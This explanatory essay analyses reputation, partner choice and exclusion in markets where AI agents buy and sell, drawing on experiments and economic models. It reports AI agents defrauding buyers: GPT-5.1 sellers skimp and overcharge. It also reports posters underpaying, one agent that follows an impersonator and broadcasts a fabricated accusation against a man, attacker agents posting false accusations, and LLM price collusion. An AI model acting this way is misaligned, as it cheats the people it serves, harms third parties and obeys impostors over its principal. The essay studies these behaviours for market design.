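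In theory, a self-interested seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. That treatment is worth 5 on average to the buyer, so a buyer that expects it should pay no more than 3. The joint gain from such a purchase is 3, half of what honest treatment would create.

Reputation doesn't change the theoretical prediction, because everyone knows that round 16 is the last. A seller has no business to protect after that round, so buyers expect fraud in it whatever the seller did in round 15. Honesty in round 15 therefore earns the seller nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom reason this far back, as the late collapse of cooperation among Wang and colleagues' players showed.

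### Low prices and near-total fraud

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had already run almost the same market with people in *The economics of credence goods* (2011). The main difference was that their sellers could also earn 1.6 by staying out. The table shows averages over all rounds:

| Sellers | Reputation | Buyers who bought | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Price paid | Buyers per active seller |
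|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Off | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 1.5 |
| People | On | 85% | 64% | 5.80 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | Off | 77% | 99.8% | 4.66 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | On | 88% | 87% | 4.63 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | Off | 67% | 100% | 3.95 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | On | 78% | 100% | 4.11 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | Off | 100% | 2% | 4.37 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | On | 99% | 5% | 5.32 | 2.9 |
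| GPT-5.1, total payoff | Off | 100% | 6% | 3.43 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | On | 100% | 3% | 3.42 | 3.1 |

Self-interested sellers started with prices that kept almost every buyer away. They lowered their prices over the first few rounds, and most buyers then entered the market, although the sellers kept cheating. Business was also much more concentrated than among people. A GPT-5.1 seller that had any customers in a round usually had about three of the four buyers, apparently because buyers chose the same low price.

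Reputation made people somewhat more honest. They gave fewer big problems the cheap treatment, and their rate of overcharging fell from 79% to 62%. Reputation affected the models less consistently. Model sellers without an objective treated more of the big problems properly, but their rate of overcharging rose from 62% to 100%. Self-interested model sellers never treated a big problem properly, with or without reputation.

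Erlei and Meub also recorded what each seller would have done for the buyers that went elsewhere. Among sellers without an objective, reputation reduced planned skimping on big problems by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 13 points in actual purchases. Buyers may therefore have given slightly more business to the less dishonest sellers.

One sentence in the sellers' instructions made far more difference than reputation did. But sellers told to maximize the total payoff charged so little that they lost about 1 per round, which no operator would accept for long. Sellers told to be fair gave the expensive treatment for about a quarter of small problems. A buyer can't write a seller's instructions, so it needs another way to influence the seller.

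When sellers maximized their own payoff, the four buyers in a market earned about $160 in total without reputation and only $55 with it, but reputation is very unlikely to have caused the difference. These sellers solved only small problems in both conditions, so the joint gain from a purchase depended only on how many problems were small. The reported incomes imply that about 69% were small without reputation and 47% with it. The different mix of problems makes incomes hard to compare across conditions, but it doesn't affect the rates of fraud, which count only big problems.

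### Why didn't the buyers deter fraud?

Each buyer had a record of the prices it had seen, the sellers it had picked and the payoffs it had received. With reputation on, buyers could use this record to identify a seller that had left a problem unsolved. Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers looked mainly at whether prices were low enough. At an average price of 4.11, a buyer that always gets the cheap treatment can expect 0.89 per round, so it would do better to stay out and take 1.6. Human buyers in the earlier experiment made a similar mistake, averaging 1.21 without reputation and 0.94 with it.

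Low prices also gave sellers no financial reason to keep customers that insisted on honest work. Honest treatment costs 4 on average, so a seller that charges about 4 makes no profit by being honest but earns 2 by always skimping. As with efficiency wages, the buyer has to pay more if it wants the seller to value the relationship.

A seller that charged 5 for either treatment would earn 1 per round by working honestly, and the buyer would get 5 instead of 0.89. Skimping on a big problem would save the seller 4. If the buyer then left for good, the seller would lose 1 in each remaining round, so it would earn more by working honestly while more than four rounds remained, at least if it didn't reason backwards from the last round. The joint gain from each purchase would double to 6, but the buyer would get all the increase, and the seller would earn less than the 2 it makes by skimping at a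 price of 4. The seller would also have lost its customers to rivals charging 4, because buyers compared prices, not results.

In another version of the market, sellers had to charge the price of the treatment they actually gave. A careful buyer can then tell from the prices which treatment is more profitable. A seller that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 on either, so it has no reason to give the wrong treatment. In single-round markets, sellers without an objective charged about 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every buyer bought anyway.

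Self-interested sellers in those markets charged about 5 and 9, and would have earned a profit of 3 at either price, but no buyer came. These sellers also intended to cheat, so buyers were better off staying away. Over 16 rounds, the rule reduced skimping among human sellers from 73% to 53%. Among GPT-5.1 sellers that were self-interested or had no objective, the rate stayed at 97% or higher.

All of this evidence comes from one model, which was a year old by late 2026, and newer models might give more weight to results. But prices would still be too low to reward honesty as long as buyers chose the cheapest seller.

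### Do bad payers lose business?

A buyer can also cheat by refusing to pay in full for good work. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) let buyers do this in a market for real tasks such as editing documents and analyzing data. The market had 25 agents running on five small or inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Every agent posted tasks for others and worked as a contractor.

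For each task, contractors submit a price and a plan without seeing each other's bids. The poster chooses a contractor by price, plan and reputation. The winner decides which model will do the work and pays for the computing. The poster then inspects the result, without seeing the official grader's score, and pays between half and all of the agreed price.

An agent's reputation consists of the share of agreed prices it has paid as a poster and the share it has received as a contractor. Contractors can check a poster's record before bidding. The market ran for 24 rounds, and every six rounds the software removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

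Posters underpaid for 14% of adequate work, paying less than 95% of the agreed price. Some of this was probably due to poor judgment. Among results that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). A contractor's record therefore reflects posters' mistakes as well as its own work.

Posters that had paid a larger share of what they owed ended up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues infer that the market eventually marginalizes posters that pay badly. This is plausible because withholding money makes a poster richer at first, so something must have outweighed that gain. But the correlation could also arise if more capable models both judge work better and earn more. Running the market without reputations, or reporting whether stingy posters received fewer bids, would have tested the inference more directly, but Liu and colleagues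 did neither.

There are other signs that agents chose their partners with some care. Many pairs came to hire each other, far more often than the 8% expected by chance. Trade also spread over more pairs over time. Wealth ended up less unequal than when agents did all their own tasks. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without.

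Agents also chose partners for worse reasons, such as model family. When Liu and colleagues let agents see which model family a partner belonged to, trade between families fell sharply and agents traded more within their own, but the quality of the work didn't improve. Model family strongly influenced the agents even though they could still see each other's payment records.

Telling agents to be honest did not consistently reduce underpayment, whereas sellers' instructions had a large effect in Erlei and Meub's market. This is probably because an honest poster still underpays if it mistakes good work for bad.

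Replacing agents six times as fast lowered both the quality of work and agents' wealth. This fits the theory that agents behave worse when they expect a shorter future. Replacement could also have lowered both by breaking up useful partnerships, and the experiment did not separate these two effects.

### When a formula does the hiring

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, also simulated a labor market, but with a fixed formula in place of buyers. In each of 100 rounds, the workers, which ran on different language models, either bid for jobs or trained to improve a skill. The formula scored each bid in proportion to

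reputation^0.6 / price^0.4,

and a matching program then assigned the jobs, with some randomness. A worker whose reputation fell by half would have to cut its price by about 65% to keep the same score.

Workers received a fixed fee however well they did the job, but bad work lowered their reputation. The experiment's design made workers lose later jobs as a result, so it can't show whether agents acting as buyers would have imposed the same penalty. Workers also couldn't do a job badly on purpose, because quality depended on skill. The closest they could come to carelessness was to skip training.

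| Worker | Market share | Reputation (out of 5) | Winning price as a share of the client's budget | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86% | 0% |
| Simple rule: bid 80% on the best-paid jobs | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80% | 11% |

GPT-OSS-120B won the most work by charging little, though it did not have the best reputation. GPT-5 came second despite hardly training and having one of the lowest reputations. Even a formula that gave reputation more weight than price didn't reliably punish workers that neglected their skills.

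Chiu and colleagues then tied pay to the quality of each job. Clients' average utility over a range of market settings rose from 0.31 to 0.66, so reputation alone had evidently left them much worse off than they could have been. Training also rose on average, but not in every setting.

Price competition made matters worse here too. When workers could see the previous round's winning prices, winning bids late in the game fell from 71% to 61% of the client's budget. In the main experiment, workers also trained less.

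Inequality in the market depended on the variety of jobs. In simulations with 100 workers that acted at random, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. Workers had a separate reputation for each type, so more of them could find a niche when there were more types. Concentration was greatest when workers could take on many jobs at once, as AI agents can, because those with the best reputations could then accept nearly every job they were offered.

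### Trades that happen only once

Experiments with real goods have tested how well agents bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let Claude agents trade their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

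People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, while people with Opus gave 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This matters for enforcement because a principal that can't tell how well its agent is doing has little reason to replace it.

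In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees at six offices swapped books through Claude agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what their owners wanted. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

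Neither project tests whether choice keeps sellers honest. The agents could turn down a bad offer, but after a deal they had no future business with each other to lose. The owners were also colleagues who met in person to hand over the goods, so anyone who had misdescribed a snowboard would have had to face the buyer. A test of enforcement would need repeated swaps between the same agents and some way for an agent to gain by describing a damaged book as new.

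### Free negotiation or central matching?

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, examined how well agents find partners. Their markets had five agents on each side, for example job seekers and companies, and each agent could have only one partner. They measured how often the result was stable, meaning that no two agents would both prefer each other to the partners they had. In an unstable match, some agent has a reason to leave and another partner who would accept it.

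In the free markets, agents had up to 30 rounds to talk and make offers. In one version the software paired them at random for each conversation, and in the other the job seekers chose whom to approach. One of the centralized alternatives was deferred acceptance, in which job seekers rank the companies and a program sends each application to the job seeker's first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections.

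| How agents found partners | Share of stable results |
|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% in every setting |
| Talking to partners of their own choice | Usually below 70%, but 99–100% in three settings |
| Talking to partners picked at random | At most 60% in any setting |

The 30 settings combined two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different preferences and stories, and each setting ran 100 times. Letting agents choose whom to talk to generally helped, but Hoshino and colleagues describe good results from free negotiation as fragile.

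Deferred acceptance also suits AI agents because no job seeker can gain by submitting a false ranking. Under two of the preference patterns tested, the models submitted their true rankings 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment.

A central program of this kind could spare buyers much of the search for a partner without judging anyone's conduct. But everyone in these markets knew everyone else's preferences, and the experiment ended once partners were matched, so no partner had a chance to cheat. In a repeated market, a buyer that received a botched file would have to rank that seller lower itself the next time, because the program can't do this for it.

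### What a buyer's agent has to do

First, the agent has to find out whether the work was good. In Erlei and Meub's market, a single unsolved problem proved that the seller had skimped, but most work is harder to judge, as the posters in Diagon found. A buyer who wants a data file cleaned can add some duplicates before sending it and count how many are still there when it comes back. A seller that misses a third of all duplicates has a 13% chance of catching every planted one if there are five, but only a 0.03% chance if there are twenty.

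The agent then has to record the result under the seller's name, together with the price and the type of job. Agents may not do this by default. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with a defined input and output, but have more trouble treating each other as distinct, long-lived peers. An agent that treats a seller as a tool may look only at the latest file and its price.

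Good records don't help an agent that still buys from whoever is cheapest, as the GPT-5.1 buyers tended to do. Suppose three sellers charge 4 and always skimp, while a fourth charges 5 and works honestly. A buyer that always takes the lowest price never finds the honest seller. A buyer that drops each seller after its first unsolved problem needs two purchases on average to expose one that skimps, and loses 1.2 compared with staying out, or 3.6 to expose all three. The honest seller then brings the buyer 3.4 more per round than staying out, so the buyer recovers the losses from even the longest search in about two rounds.

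An operator could use ordinary code, rather than the language model's judgment, to block a seller after a failed check and to limit how much more the agent may pay for a reliable one. Allowing a higher price matters because an instruction simply to minimize cost would rule out the honest seller in the example.

The seller must also know why it lost the customer. GPT-5.1 sellers saw their own prices, profits and number of buyers, but not why other buyers had stayed away. A seller with only this information could easily conclude that its price was too high, and cut both price and quality. A buyer that leaves over a botched file should therefore tell the seller why, which combines exit with what Hirschman called voice.

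## When does leaving bad partners shut out good ones?

A buyer that blocks every seller after a failed check will sometimes block an honest one. The seller's server may have crashed halfway through the file, or a rival may have invented the complaint. If the buyer keeps the failure to itself, the seller loses one customer. If the buyer tells others, they also stop sending it files, and the seller gets few chances to show that its work is usually good. The failure makes up most of its recent record, so buyers that have never dealt with it stay away too. In an exclusion spiral like this, being avoided removes an agent's chances to show it is reliable, so other agents avoid it more.

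### The price of one accident

Suppose an honest seller in the data-cleaning trade fails by accident on 2% of its jobs. Its chance of failing at least once is 64% over 50 jobs (1 − 0.98^50) and 87% over 100.

Suppose also that the seller earns 2 per week and has a 99% chance of staying in business for another week. If nobody reacted to its accidents, its business would be worth 200 on average. But buyers can't tell an accident from cheating, so they respond to both in the same way:

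| Response to a failure | Value of an honest business | A seller that botches every file works | Largest gain from cheating deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer leaves, and replacing it takes a week | 196 | 1 week in 2 | 1.9 |
| All buyers refuse for ten weeks, then forget | 168 | 1 week in 11 | 15.6 |
| All buyers refuse forever | 67 | Once | 65 |

A permanent shared blacklist destroys two-thirds of the value of an honest business. It deters much larger thefts than the loss of one customer for a week does, but that milder penalty is already enough to deter skimping on an ordinary file, which saves only 1. A permanent blacklist therefore makes sense only for jobs on which a cheat could gain a great deal, such as moving a whole database.

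The blacklist is also less effective against cheats than the table suggests, because they can escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. A seller that botches every file has no good ratings to lose by doing this, while an honest seller would lose all of its good ratings.

### Why a bad record persists

Buyers can keep underrating a seller even if they don't avoid it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example in which payoffs vary around a true average of zero. A learner samples two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The final average is below zero about 59% of the time.

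This happens because the learner corrects good impressions more thoroughly than bad ones. A first impression of +1 shrinks to 1/6 on average after ten more samples, but a first impression of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more. The error disappears if the learner keeps sampling long enough. Learners who weigh all the evidence correctly are right on average, but Denrell proves that, with normally distributed payoffs, most of them still end up too pessimistic, while a smaller number are too optimistic by a larger amount.

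Sharing opinions can spread such errors to agents with no experience of the seller. In Wu and Silva's simulations (*Gossip Agents*, 2026), learning agents average their opinions of each other with those of their neighbors. This gossip encouraged cooperation, but Wu and Silva warn that it can also produce consensus on a wrong assessment. An agent's reputation stays unchanged while nobody observes it, so an agent that everyone avoids would keep its bad reputation indefinitely.

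The original report may also be false. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher impersonated an agent's owner, made up a serious accusation against a man and told the agent to ban him and spread the news. The agent replied that it was acting immediately, emailed its entire mailing list and others, and tried to post about him on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Other agents may be harder to fool. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) added two attackers to a group of language-model agents that publicly reported on each other. The attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents earned more than the attackers, because capable models compared reports and discounted the fabricated ones. But agents occasionally criticized cooperators even when nobody was trying to deceive them.

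### Sellers that nobody has tried

A newcomer can be shut out even if it has never failed a partner. In *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agent marketplaces that bases its ratings on payments, a new seller has no rating until at least one buyer with a related payment history adopts it. That first buyer takes all the risk, and the others learn the result without taking any.

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested whether employers hire too few beginners. She hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave each a public evaluation, either detailed or brief. Being hired and getting a more detailed evaluation each substantially improved workers' later employment. Under assumptions she considers plausible, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment, which suggests that some of these workers should have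 had jobs already.

How badly newcomers do depends partly on which events are recorded. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) models an employer choosing between two workers, one of whom seems very slightly more likely to be good. The employer learns about a worker only by employing them.

In some jobs, such as high-stakes sales, good workers stand out through occasional big successes. The employer starts with the favorite and thinks less of that worker after each week without a success. Suppose the favorite has a 91% chance of being good, the other worker has a 90% chance, and a good worker has a success about once every ten weeks. By the model's formula, the favorite's advantage lasts just over a week. If the favorite has had no success by then, the employer divides the work equally between the two.

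In other jobs, such as flying airliners, bad workers stand out through occasional failures. Each week without a failure now raises the employer's opinion of the favorite, so the other worker gets nothing until the favorite fails. As the initial difference between the workers shrinks to nothing, the second worker's expected income as a share of the favorite's approaches

(1 − p) × λ/(λ + r),

where p is the chance that the favorite is good, λ is the rate at which a bad worker fails, and r is the rate at which the future is discounted. If p is 0.9, the second worker can expect at most 10% of the favorite's income, even though the two are practically identical. In a larger version of the model, letting wages adjust doesn't solve the problem, because employers still hire the workers with the best prospects first.

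Data cleaning looks more like the second kind of job, since properly cleaned files are much alike and buyers mainly notice failures. A favorite that can copy itself could take every job, leaving even less for newcomers in a market where a few sellers already have most of the customers. However, the formula assumes that good workers never fail. If they sometimes do, rivals get more chances. Bardhi and colleagues prove that a gap remains in that case if the employer and workers are impatient enough, and they say their main results are qualitatively unchanged.

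A system that actively evaluates newcomers can avoid locking them out. *Holos* (2026), a platform for large numbers of language-model agents, simulated a market in which one excellent and one weak agent joined halfway through. The excellent newcomer soon received significantly more work than the others, while the weak one received little. This is encouraging, but an excellent agent is an easy case, and the test doesn't show what would happen to a good newcomer that failed at its first job.

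### Why is this seller available?

Buyers may also distrust a seller because it is looking for work. In the earlier example with 900 reliable agents and 100 unreliable ones, only 47% of the agents in the matching pool were reliable, because most of the reliable ones already had partners. A buyer that knows this should be more careful with a seller from the pool than with one chosen at random from the population.

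If 5% of good partnerships end each round, a good partner is worth 40 on average. A buyer whose only alternative is to do without a seller should try a randomly chosen one as long as it would lose less than 360 to a bad seller, but for a seller from the pool, that limit falls to 36. An honest seller that has just lost a customer through an accident might therefore still get ordinary files, but not a company's payroll data.

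Cavounidis and Lang, in *Discrimination and Worker Evaluation*, show how such suspicion can sustain itself. In their model of the American labor market, employers keep white workers without monitoring them, but monitor Black workers and fire those who receive a negative signal. The fired workers return to the pool of job seekers and lower its average productivity, which gives employers a reason to keep monitoring Black workers and paying them less. This can continue even if Black workers are more productive overall.

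Availability should be a weaker signal for software, since a good agent can usually run another copy of itself. Buyers might instead look at how many customers a seller has, which would again put newcomers at a disadvantage.

### Popularity without merit

When agents choose partners partly by popularity, an early lead can grow regardless of ability. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied this with language-model agents that had to answer questions together or debate them. Each agent had only one of the five pieces of evidence it needed. The paper describes a testbed of 100 agents, but its settings produce about 54, because each network starts with four agents and adds another in about half of the 100 steps.

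At each step, the software selected possible pairs. One agent wrote a one-paragraph pitch to persuade a second to work with it. The second agent accepted or refused, and decided how much text, how many rounds and how much reasoning to devote to the exchange. It saw the first agent's evidence, role and model, but no record of its past work. Its instructions were to judge reliability by how persuasive, representative and confident the pitch was.

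When the agents differed only in their models, the stronger model usually became more central. GPT-4.1 overtook GPT-4.1 mini, for example, and Gemini 3.5 Flash overtook Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Roles could reverse this. Agents prompted to explain answers became more central than agents prompted to verify them, and debaters arguing for a position became more central than those arguing against it, even when the verifiers and opponents ran on the stronger Gemini model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect.

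They then fixed the networks and let the agents communicate for five more rounds. Correct answers spread when the more reliable agents were central, and false claims spread when the less reliable ones were. Reducing the central agents' influence modestly improved accuracy in networks centered on less reliable agents but lowered it in networks centered on more reliable ones. All agents in these accuracy tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the tests cover cases where the wrong roles become central but not cases where the wrong models do.

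The software also selected a type of agent more often if that type had already communicated more. Under the paper's formula and settings, a type with half the agents and 80% of the communication would get about 74% of the selections at the end of a run. An early lead therefore brought more opportunities, whatever the agents thought of the pitches. Their judgments still influenced which type got ahead, but the experiment can't show how large the gap would have become if all agents had been equally visible. Real marketplaces tend to show popular sellers first, so this selection rule is realistic.

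Language models also favor popular partners when they can see every agent. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024), new agents joined a growing network one at a time and chose whom to connect with. All the models tested preferred agents that already had many connections, and this preference was stronger in newer models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than in GPT-3.5.

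The models preferred similar partners too, even when the similarity was trivial. A shared favorite color mattered about as much as a shared hobby, though a shared lucky number mattered little. In a test based on Facebook data from one American college, GPT-4o mini chose among 15 candidates. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied a candidate's odds of being chosen by about 8, while the same increase in popularity multiplied them by 1.4. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were about 1.7 and 1.6. With data from a company, the models instead preferred dissimilar partners, apparently because employees wanted to connect with managers.

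These models are old by late 2026, and choosing friends is different from hiring a data cleaner. But Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, found the same preference outside the laboratory, among 32,000 language-model agents on the social network Chirper.ai. Agents in the Diagon market likewise favored partners from their own model family. An honest seller running on an unusual model may therefore get fewer chances to build a record. Hiding the model's name from buyers would remove this disadvantage, but buyers would lose some useful information about the seller's ability.

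### What do the remedies give to cheats?

The simplest form of forgiveness is to wait for more evidence. If buyers exclude a seller only after its fourth failure in 50 jobs, they exclude 1.8% of honest sellers instead of 64%, and they still catch 99.4% of sellers that botch a fifth of their files. But a calculating seller can deliberately botch a few files without reaching the limit, and it will choose the ones where cheating is most profitable. Buyers could reduce this risk by counting failures on valuable jobs more heavily.

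Forgiveness can also mean readmitting sellers that really did cheat. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that this can help even when nobody makes mistakes. In its example, Ann, Bob and Carol all work with each other, and Ann cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, both drop Ann forever. They then have only each other to lose, so they can trust each other no more than two isolated partners could. If Bob keeps quiet, Carol will still make the larger effort that was safe among three partners, and Bob can cheat her.

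Victims therefore have a reason to hide what happened, and permanent exclusion sustains no more cooperation than pairs could achieve alone. If Ann can eventually return, Bob has future cooperation with her to lose, so he is more willing to report honestly. Ali and Miller prove that temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion if the players are patient enough or the group is large enough.

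Fading records make readmission automatic, but they can fail if buyers see too much. Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), in *Community Enforcement of Trust*, model lenders who can see exactly when each borrower last defaulted within a limited period. A borrower whose default is about to disappear from the record has as much reason to repay as one with a clean record, so lending to that borrower is profitable. But if lenders forgive defaults one period early, borrowers whose defaults have one more period left on the record become safe too. Repeating this argument eliminates exclusion entirely, so borrowers have no reason to repay and lending collapses.

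A record that shows only whether a borrower has defaulted recently, and not when, prevents this. Lenders can't tell nearly rehabilitated borrowers from those who defaulted more recently and are more likely to default again, so they can have good reason to refuse the whole group. In the data-cleaning trade, the ten-week exclusion would work better if buyers saw only "failed in the last ten weeks", rather than the week of the failure. Cheats benefit from knowing when they can start again, but the table above shows that the wait can still deter fairly large thefts.

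Trial tasks help newcomers and sellers trying to recover from a failure. A detailed score is better than a pass or fail. In the model of Bardhi and colleagues, even an almost perfectly accurate pass-fail test lets the less favored worker start first at most a quarter of the time, because when both workers pass, the employer still picks the favorite. A fine enough score can raise this to nearly half. But a trial measures ability better than honesty. A cheat can do the small job well and botch the next large one. If new names are easy to get, it can also botch trial after trial, collecting payment under a different name each time. Buyers should therefore keep trials small and increase job size gradually.

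Buyers can also reserve some of their jobs for sellers they would normally pass over. Suppose a buyer earns 2 per job from its regular seller and sends 5% of its jobs to sellers from the pool in the earlier example. It earns an average of 0.42 on each of those jobs, so reserving them lowers its income by about 4%. Cheats get some of the reserved jobs, but never more than 5% of the buyer's business. Bardhi and colleagues cite work by Li, Raymond and Bergman in which an algorithm designed to explore when screening applicants selected better and more diverse workers.

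A marketplace can encourage exploration by showing less about the leaders. In *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, Vellodi (2026) finds in a theoretical model that suppressing reviews of highly rated firms encourages new firms to enter and benefits consumers. An earlier version of the paper explains that when customers see every review, new and struggling firms get feedback so slowly that some good ones give up. The model treats each firm's quality as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that hiding reviews could help cheats, since a top seller has less to fear from a bad review that nobody sees. A marketplace could avoid this by hiding only the positive reviews of top sellers.

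An appeal is most useful against false reports. A seller accused of leaving duplicates in a file can ask a third agent to count them, if the buyer lets that agent see its records. If the seller did leave duplicates by accident, the count will only confirm the failure, so the seller needs forgiveness instead. Cheats would appeal every time if buyers kept hiring them while a case was open. A fee refunded only if the appeal succeeds would discourage this, but it would also deter honest sellers with little money.

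There is little evidence yet on how AI agents respond to being excluded, and the closest evidence is about people. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) followed Wikipedia editors after temporary blocks and found that a block's effect depended less on its severity than on whether the editor thought it appropriate. Although an AI agent may not resent an unfair exclusion, its operator might, and may move the agent to another marketplace instead of improving its work.

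## When does partner choice hold a cartel together?

The honest sellers in the last section lost business because buyers mistook them for bad ones. A seller can also be shut out by rivals who know its work is good. Suppose it cleans every file properly but charges less than the other sellers would like, and they stop sending it customers. The same threat of exclusion keeps careless sellers honest. It enforces whatever the group rewards, whether that is good work, high prices or flattering ratings.

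A collusive club is a group that uses selective dealing and the threat of expulsion to sustain cooperation at outsiders' expense. Its members cooperate by giving up the quick profit from undercutting one another so that all can charge more. Buyers pay the higher prices and have no say in the arrangement.

### Three sellers and a referral list

Suppose 30 files need cleaning each week and three sellers do all the work. Careful cleaning costs them $4 per file, and they would charge about $5 if they competed. Instead, they run a referral list that sends buyers to each member in turn, and they remove anyone who charges less than $7. Each seller cleans 10 files a week and makes $30 in profit.

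Some buyers ignore the list and compare prices themselves. A member that charges slightly less than $7 wins all these buyers. It also keeps its share of the referrals until the end of the week, when the others notice and remove it from the list. Suppose the others keep charging $7 and this member has an 80% chance each week of staying in business for another week, so it can expect four more on average.

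| Buyers who compare prices | Extra profit in the first week | Change in profit over later weeks | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | $6 | −$84 | No |
| 6 of 30 | $12 | −$48 | No |
| 9 of 30 | $18 | −$12 | Yes |
| 12 of 30 | $24 | +$24 | Yes |

With six such buyers, for example, the undercutter cleans 14 files in the first week but only six in each later week. The club holds together if at most 29% of buyers compare prices. Those buyers are the expelled seller's outside option, and a better outside option weakens the threat of expulsion, as with w earlier.

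Expulsion also costs the other members nothing. With six buyers comparing prices, the two remaining sellers share the 24 referrals, and each makes $36 a week instead of $30. A price war would hurt them as well as the cheat, so the threat of expulsion is easier to believe than the threat of a price war. However, the extra income also gives them a reason to invent an offense.

Software can spot a price cut immediately, which removes the extra profit in the first week. But this raises the limit only from 29% to 33%, because an expelled seller can still earn enough from buyers who compare prices. Software also makes comparing prices easy, so the club should struggle when most buyers use agents that check every seller. It would do better if those agents relied on the club's list, or if the club controlled something a seller needs, such as its ratings.

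New sellers weaken the club too. If they join, each member gets fewer referrals and has less to lose. With six buyers comparing prices, the club could take in a fourth member but not a fifth. If a new seller stays outside and charges $5, it takes those six buyers, and each member's profit falls to $24. The other buyers could then save $2 per file by comparing prices.

Adding sellers also reduced collusion among language-model sellers that had no referral list, although not at every step. This result comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), as summarized by Cahyono (2026) in *Sticky Collusion*.

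Members could use the same list to enforce false ratings. If members refer buyers only to sellers that give them perfect scores, a member that reports a botched file loses its referrals. The fake ratings described earlier came largely from reviewers that appeared to share an owner, but a club would give separate owners a reason to post them.

### Merchants and dress designers

The best-known historical case of enforcement by exclusion is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh century who traded around the Mediterranean through agents in distant ports. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economist Avner Greif studied letters that had survived in a Cairo synagogue. He argued that the merchants hired agents from their own group and would all refuse to hire an agent who had cheated any of them. In his later model of the coalition, a merchant can pay an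 agent less and still trust him, because an agent who cheats has poor prospects elsewhere.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They found little support in the letters for punishment by the whole group, and pointed to merchants who used courts and did business with outsiders. Greif defended his reading in a reply the same year. The case is therefore uncertain evidence that exclusion can replace courts. It is not evidence of a cartel, because the offense was cheating a merchant, not charging too little. But in Greif's account membership depended on origin, so an agent from another community could not join just by being honest.

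In competition law, an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with someone is called a group boycott. One famous American boycott had a respectable purpose, which was to stop the copying of dress designs. The designers refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal despite this purpose. The Court also objected that the guild had set up private tribunals to try and punish offenders.

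A group can sometimes expel a member legally. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the member needed to compete. A single buyer that drops a careless seller faces even less legal risk, since it has made no agreement with anyone. Buyers that share ratings and then decide separately are easier to defend than buyers that agree to obey a common blacklist.

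### Do language models form cartels?

Language models can keep prices high without an agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. The agents could see each other's prices but couldn't send messages.

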